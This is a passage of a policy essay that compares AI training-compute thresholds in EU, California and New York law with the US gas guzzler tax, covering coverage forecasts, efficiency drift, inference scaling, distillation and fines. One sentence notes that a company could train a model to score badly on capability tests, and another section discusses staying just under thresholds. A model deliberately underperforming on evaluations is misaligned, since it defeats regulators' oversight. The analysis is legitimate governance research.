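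Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same process for the present thresholds. They assumed that the compute available for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would spend 30 to 40 percent of it on training models for release. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions of earlier years, when roughly 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Running this 1,000 times with different assumptions gave a range of counts. The table shows the medians:

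| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New that year, within a factor of 10 of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The 90 percent intervals for 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's intervals, but this is a modest test because Kumar and Manning had fitted the method to data from those years. They also count models worldwide, including some that neither European nor American law would reach.

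These figures are numbers of models, but the share of models covered also rises, at least among the largest ones. None of the 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 was above 10^26 FLOP. By the end of 2028, 165 models would be above 10^25 FLOP, and about half of them would also be above 10^26.

It is hard to tell which models a compute threshold covers even today. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI also searched for models whose benchmark scores matched those of models it knew to be above 10^25 FLOP. The method is reasonable, but an efficient model can get the same score with less compute.

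Published sources disagree about whether any AI model has passed 10^26 FLOP. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets California's threshold, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 passed it in February 2025, and expects more than 200 models above it by 2030. Epoch AI's account is more convincing because it rests on estimates for individual models. Brookings also says that five to eight companies fall under the law, which seems inconsistent with its claim that no model meets the threshold. This problem doesn't arise with the gas guzzler tax, since every car on sale has an official rating and the IRS keeps a list of the taxed ones.

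### Equal capability below the line

Algorithmic efficiency moves coverage the other way. Suppose a certain capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, and the compute needed for it falls by a constant factor each year:

| Years later | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

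A developer could build an equally capable model below California's threshold almost immediately. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so a developer could do the same there only after about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one.

Researchers disagree about the true rate. In 2024, Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, or a little under 3-fold a year. Their uncertainty range was from less than 2-fold to more than 5-fold. Some later estimates based on benchmark scores are around 6-fold. In late 2025, Gundlach and colleagues argued that most of the historical gain came from switching to the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, and that this switch helped large models far more than small ones. If they are right, the table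 may exaggerate how soon a small developer could match today's leading models, and future progress depends partly on whether someone finds another improvement of that size.

But all of these rates are fast compared with how long a statute stays in force. Even if the compute needed only halved each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 after a little over three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

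The gas guzzler tax has no equivalent of this second drift, because mpg measures a car's performance, while training compute is an input. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP two years from now would be as capable as one that needs 9 × 10^26 FLOP today.

### Up or down?

Anyone who wanted to update the gas guzzler threshold would raise it, but it is uncertain whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered. That depends on what the law is for.

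The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Commission may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this definition as covering a set of models that changes as the frontier advances, in which case the threshold has to rise too. On that reading, 10^25 FLOP is already too low, because a model can pass it with a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

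California's definition of catastrophic risk is absolute. Fifty deaths count the same whether or not the model involved was among that year's largest. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is dangerous enough to need a safety plan, an equally capable one trained with 10^25 should need one too, which is a reason to lower California's threshold. The European and Californian thresholds could both be out of date and need to move toward each other.

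Heim and Koessler give several reasons not to lower a threshold as fast as efficiency improves. Society may get better at defending itself, and regulators may learn that models of a certain size are less dangerous than they feared. A lower threshold also covers smaller organizations. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024, and cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the same capability would cost about $4 million two years later. Many startups and some universities could afford that, and a regulator that had lowered the threshold to match would have to supervise all of them.

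### Whether drift weakens the rule

Lost coverage is a clear weakness of the tax, because a car above 22.5 mpg owes nothing. Whether it is also a weakness of a compute threshold depends on what happens to a model after it crosses the threshold.

Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should work only as a first filter. Training compute is imperfectly correlated with a model's prediction error, as prediction error is with capabilities and capabilities are with risk. So they would use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and evaluations to decide which safeguards are necessary. Flagging a good many harmless models does little damage, particularly in the EU, where a provider can show that its model was wrongly included, but missing a dangerous one is a more serious error.

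Their best argument for compute is that a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, while a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. The AI Act relies on this in Recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces online. It says that training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute in advance, so a provider must notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

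An AI law that copied the tax and measured performance would have no standard test like the one carmakers and EPA share. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score, that testers can't easily prove a capability is absent, and that a company could train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. A performance threshold would be more meaningful than a compute threshold, but much harder to enforce until somebody solves these problems.

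In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that compute is a good enough filter. She objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed number to work. Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B despite having less than a twentieth of the parameters.

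That example is weaker than it looks, because parameters aren't compute. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, the small model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and the large one 3.8 × 10^24, or about five times as much. The efficiency gain is real, but it is only fivefold, between models released about seven months apart, and both models are far below every threshold in the general AI laws. Her broader point about fixed numbers still holds, and Heim and Koessler concede much of it. They also expect thresholds to need updating, and they accept that compute could become a worse proxy for risk. They object that she judges thresholds as if they had to measure risk on their own.

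Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers from Cohere, the AI company where she led a research group, also recommends dynamic thresholds. A moving threshold could keep the number of covered models steady. In Kumar and Manning's last column, a line at one-tenth of the largest model would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028. But such a line has the same flaw as one indexed to the average car. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the line is at 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model ten times larger, the line jumps to 5 × 10^26, and new models just below that are not covered, even though they are as risky as they would have been the day before.

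Defenders of compute thresholds have also had to concede some points since 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 fits that argument poorly, at least if only pretraining counts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining because, they said, later stages usually added about 1 percent more compute. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so California's decision to count it looks wiser. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, takes a middle position. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to prepare to replace the metric as well as the number.

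### Is there an equivalent of the truck exemption?

The truck exemption shrank the tax's coverage more than improvements in cars' fuel economy did. Several ways of improving an AI model could similarly shrink the coverage of compute thresholds, because they add a lot of capability with little or no training compute.

Inference compute is the compute a model uses when it answers a question. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it write many answers and pick the best, without further training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The effect has limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Adding inference compute to the threshold would be difficult, because the total would then depend on how each customer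 uses the model.

Fine-tuning counts toward the American thresholds, but counting it makes little difference. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a model is pretrained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned with another 1 percent, its legal total is 5.05 × 10^25, about half of California's threshold. If the improvements match those estimates, the model performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

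Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the state's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. The amended definition, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, has only the 10^26 figure. The EU's AI Act partly addresses distillation, since one of its recitals counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

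Developers would use inference and distillation even if no threshold existed, because these methods make models better or cheaper, just as buyers mostly chose SUVs for reasons unrelated to the tax. The legal mechanism is different, because a 15 mpg SUV is exempt by category, however badly it does in the test, while a distilled model is in the regulated category but has a low compute figure.

Specialized biology models are a closer match for the trucks. SB 53 covers only models designed for general use, so it exempts a model built solely to design proteins, however much compute was used to train it. Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but it ended when the order was revoked. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold makes sense, because these models need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and many laboratories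 could build them. Legislators in 1978 also had plausible reasons for exempting trucks from the gas guzzler tax.

### Training just under a line

Carmakers adjust cars to rate just above 22.5 mpg, and a developer could likewise stop training just below a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to evade because a developer who uses less of it gets a less capable model. That is much less true of small reductions than of large ones. Cutting a run from 1.05 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP reduces compute by 6 percent and avoids the EU's presumption of systemic risk. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would make up for the lost compute in about three weeks.

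The companies most likely to do this are in the second tier. A developer competing at 5 × 10^26 FLOP can't get below the 10^25 threshold without giving up most of what makes its model competitive, but one planning a run near the threshold could stay under it with little loss. Kumar and Manning mention that the rules could make companies less willing to release models the rules cover, which would lower the counts.

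No study appears to have found bunching below a compute threshold, and it would be hard to detect. Sallee and Slemrod had 1,221 taxed car models with ratings to the nearest tenth of a mile per gallon. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and for many of them compute is an estimate that could be off by far more than 6 percent. Hooker writes that the rules also leave developers room to choose what they count. A company near the threshold might therefore be able to report a figure below it without changing the model.

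### Revenue tests and fines

Both American state laws contain fixed dollar amounts. Inflation weakens a fixed fine, as it weakened the gas guzzler tax, but makes a fixed revenue test stricter, because more companies reach $500 million. If prices rose again by as much as they have since 1991, the $500 million test would be equivalent to about $200 million in today's money, and a $1 million fine to about $400,000.

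The fines are small to begin with. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to owe the fuller duties. New York originally set its maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The legislature made this 90 percent cut before the law took effect, while inflation has taken 35 years to reduce the gas guzzler tax's value by about 60 percent.

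A different kind of dollar amount, a minimum compute cost, would have raised the effective compute threshold without another vote. New York's original definition required a frontier model to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so cost was already the stricter condition. As chips improved, the same sum would have bought more compute, and the threshold would have risen with it. This would have kept small developers exempt, but it would also have exempted increasingly capable models. The amended definition seems to have dropped both the cost condition and the clause on distillation.

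### Will anyone repair the number?

Congress has not changed the 22.5 mpg threshold since it took effect in 1986, but it is too early to accuse legislators of neglecting AI thresholds in the same way. The gas guzzler threshold was still reasonably current in 2004, after 18 years. The AI thresholds are only a few years old, although they have gone further out of date in that time.

Legislators in New York and Europe have so far revised their AI laws without changing the compute thresholds. According to Pozza, Scott and White, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and a bill to amend it followed on January 6, 2026. The final version kept the 10^26 threshold. In Europe, a July 2026 law amended other parts of the AI Act but left the 10^25 threshold in place. Congress likewise amended the gas guzzler tax four times without changing its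 threshold, but the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without waiting for legislators.

California considered giving an agency similar power. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have started with thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in cost. A new Frontier Model Division would have been able to set the compute threshold from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 53 uses the yearly recommendation instead.

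The tax's history is most useful for predicting who will ask to change a compute threshold. Nobody lost money when cars passed 22.5 mpg and stopped owing the tax, so nobody pressed Congress very hard to raise the threshold. A developer whose capable model falls below a compute threshold has no reason to complain either, and outsiders may not find out. But as more companies' models cross the threshold, each company has a reason to lobby for a higher one. Regulators who don't want to supervise 165 models may agree.

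Changes to a compute threshold are therefore more likely to narrow its coverage than to widen it. New York's amendment, for example, reduced the number of developers with the heaviest duties. A serious incident involving a model below the threshold could change the politics quickly, much as the oil embargo did for cars. Without one, the case for a lower threshold will depend mostly on officials assigned to look for problems, such as those at California's Department of Technology. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, but the Legislature does not have to adopt them.
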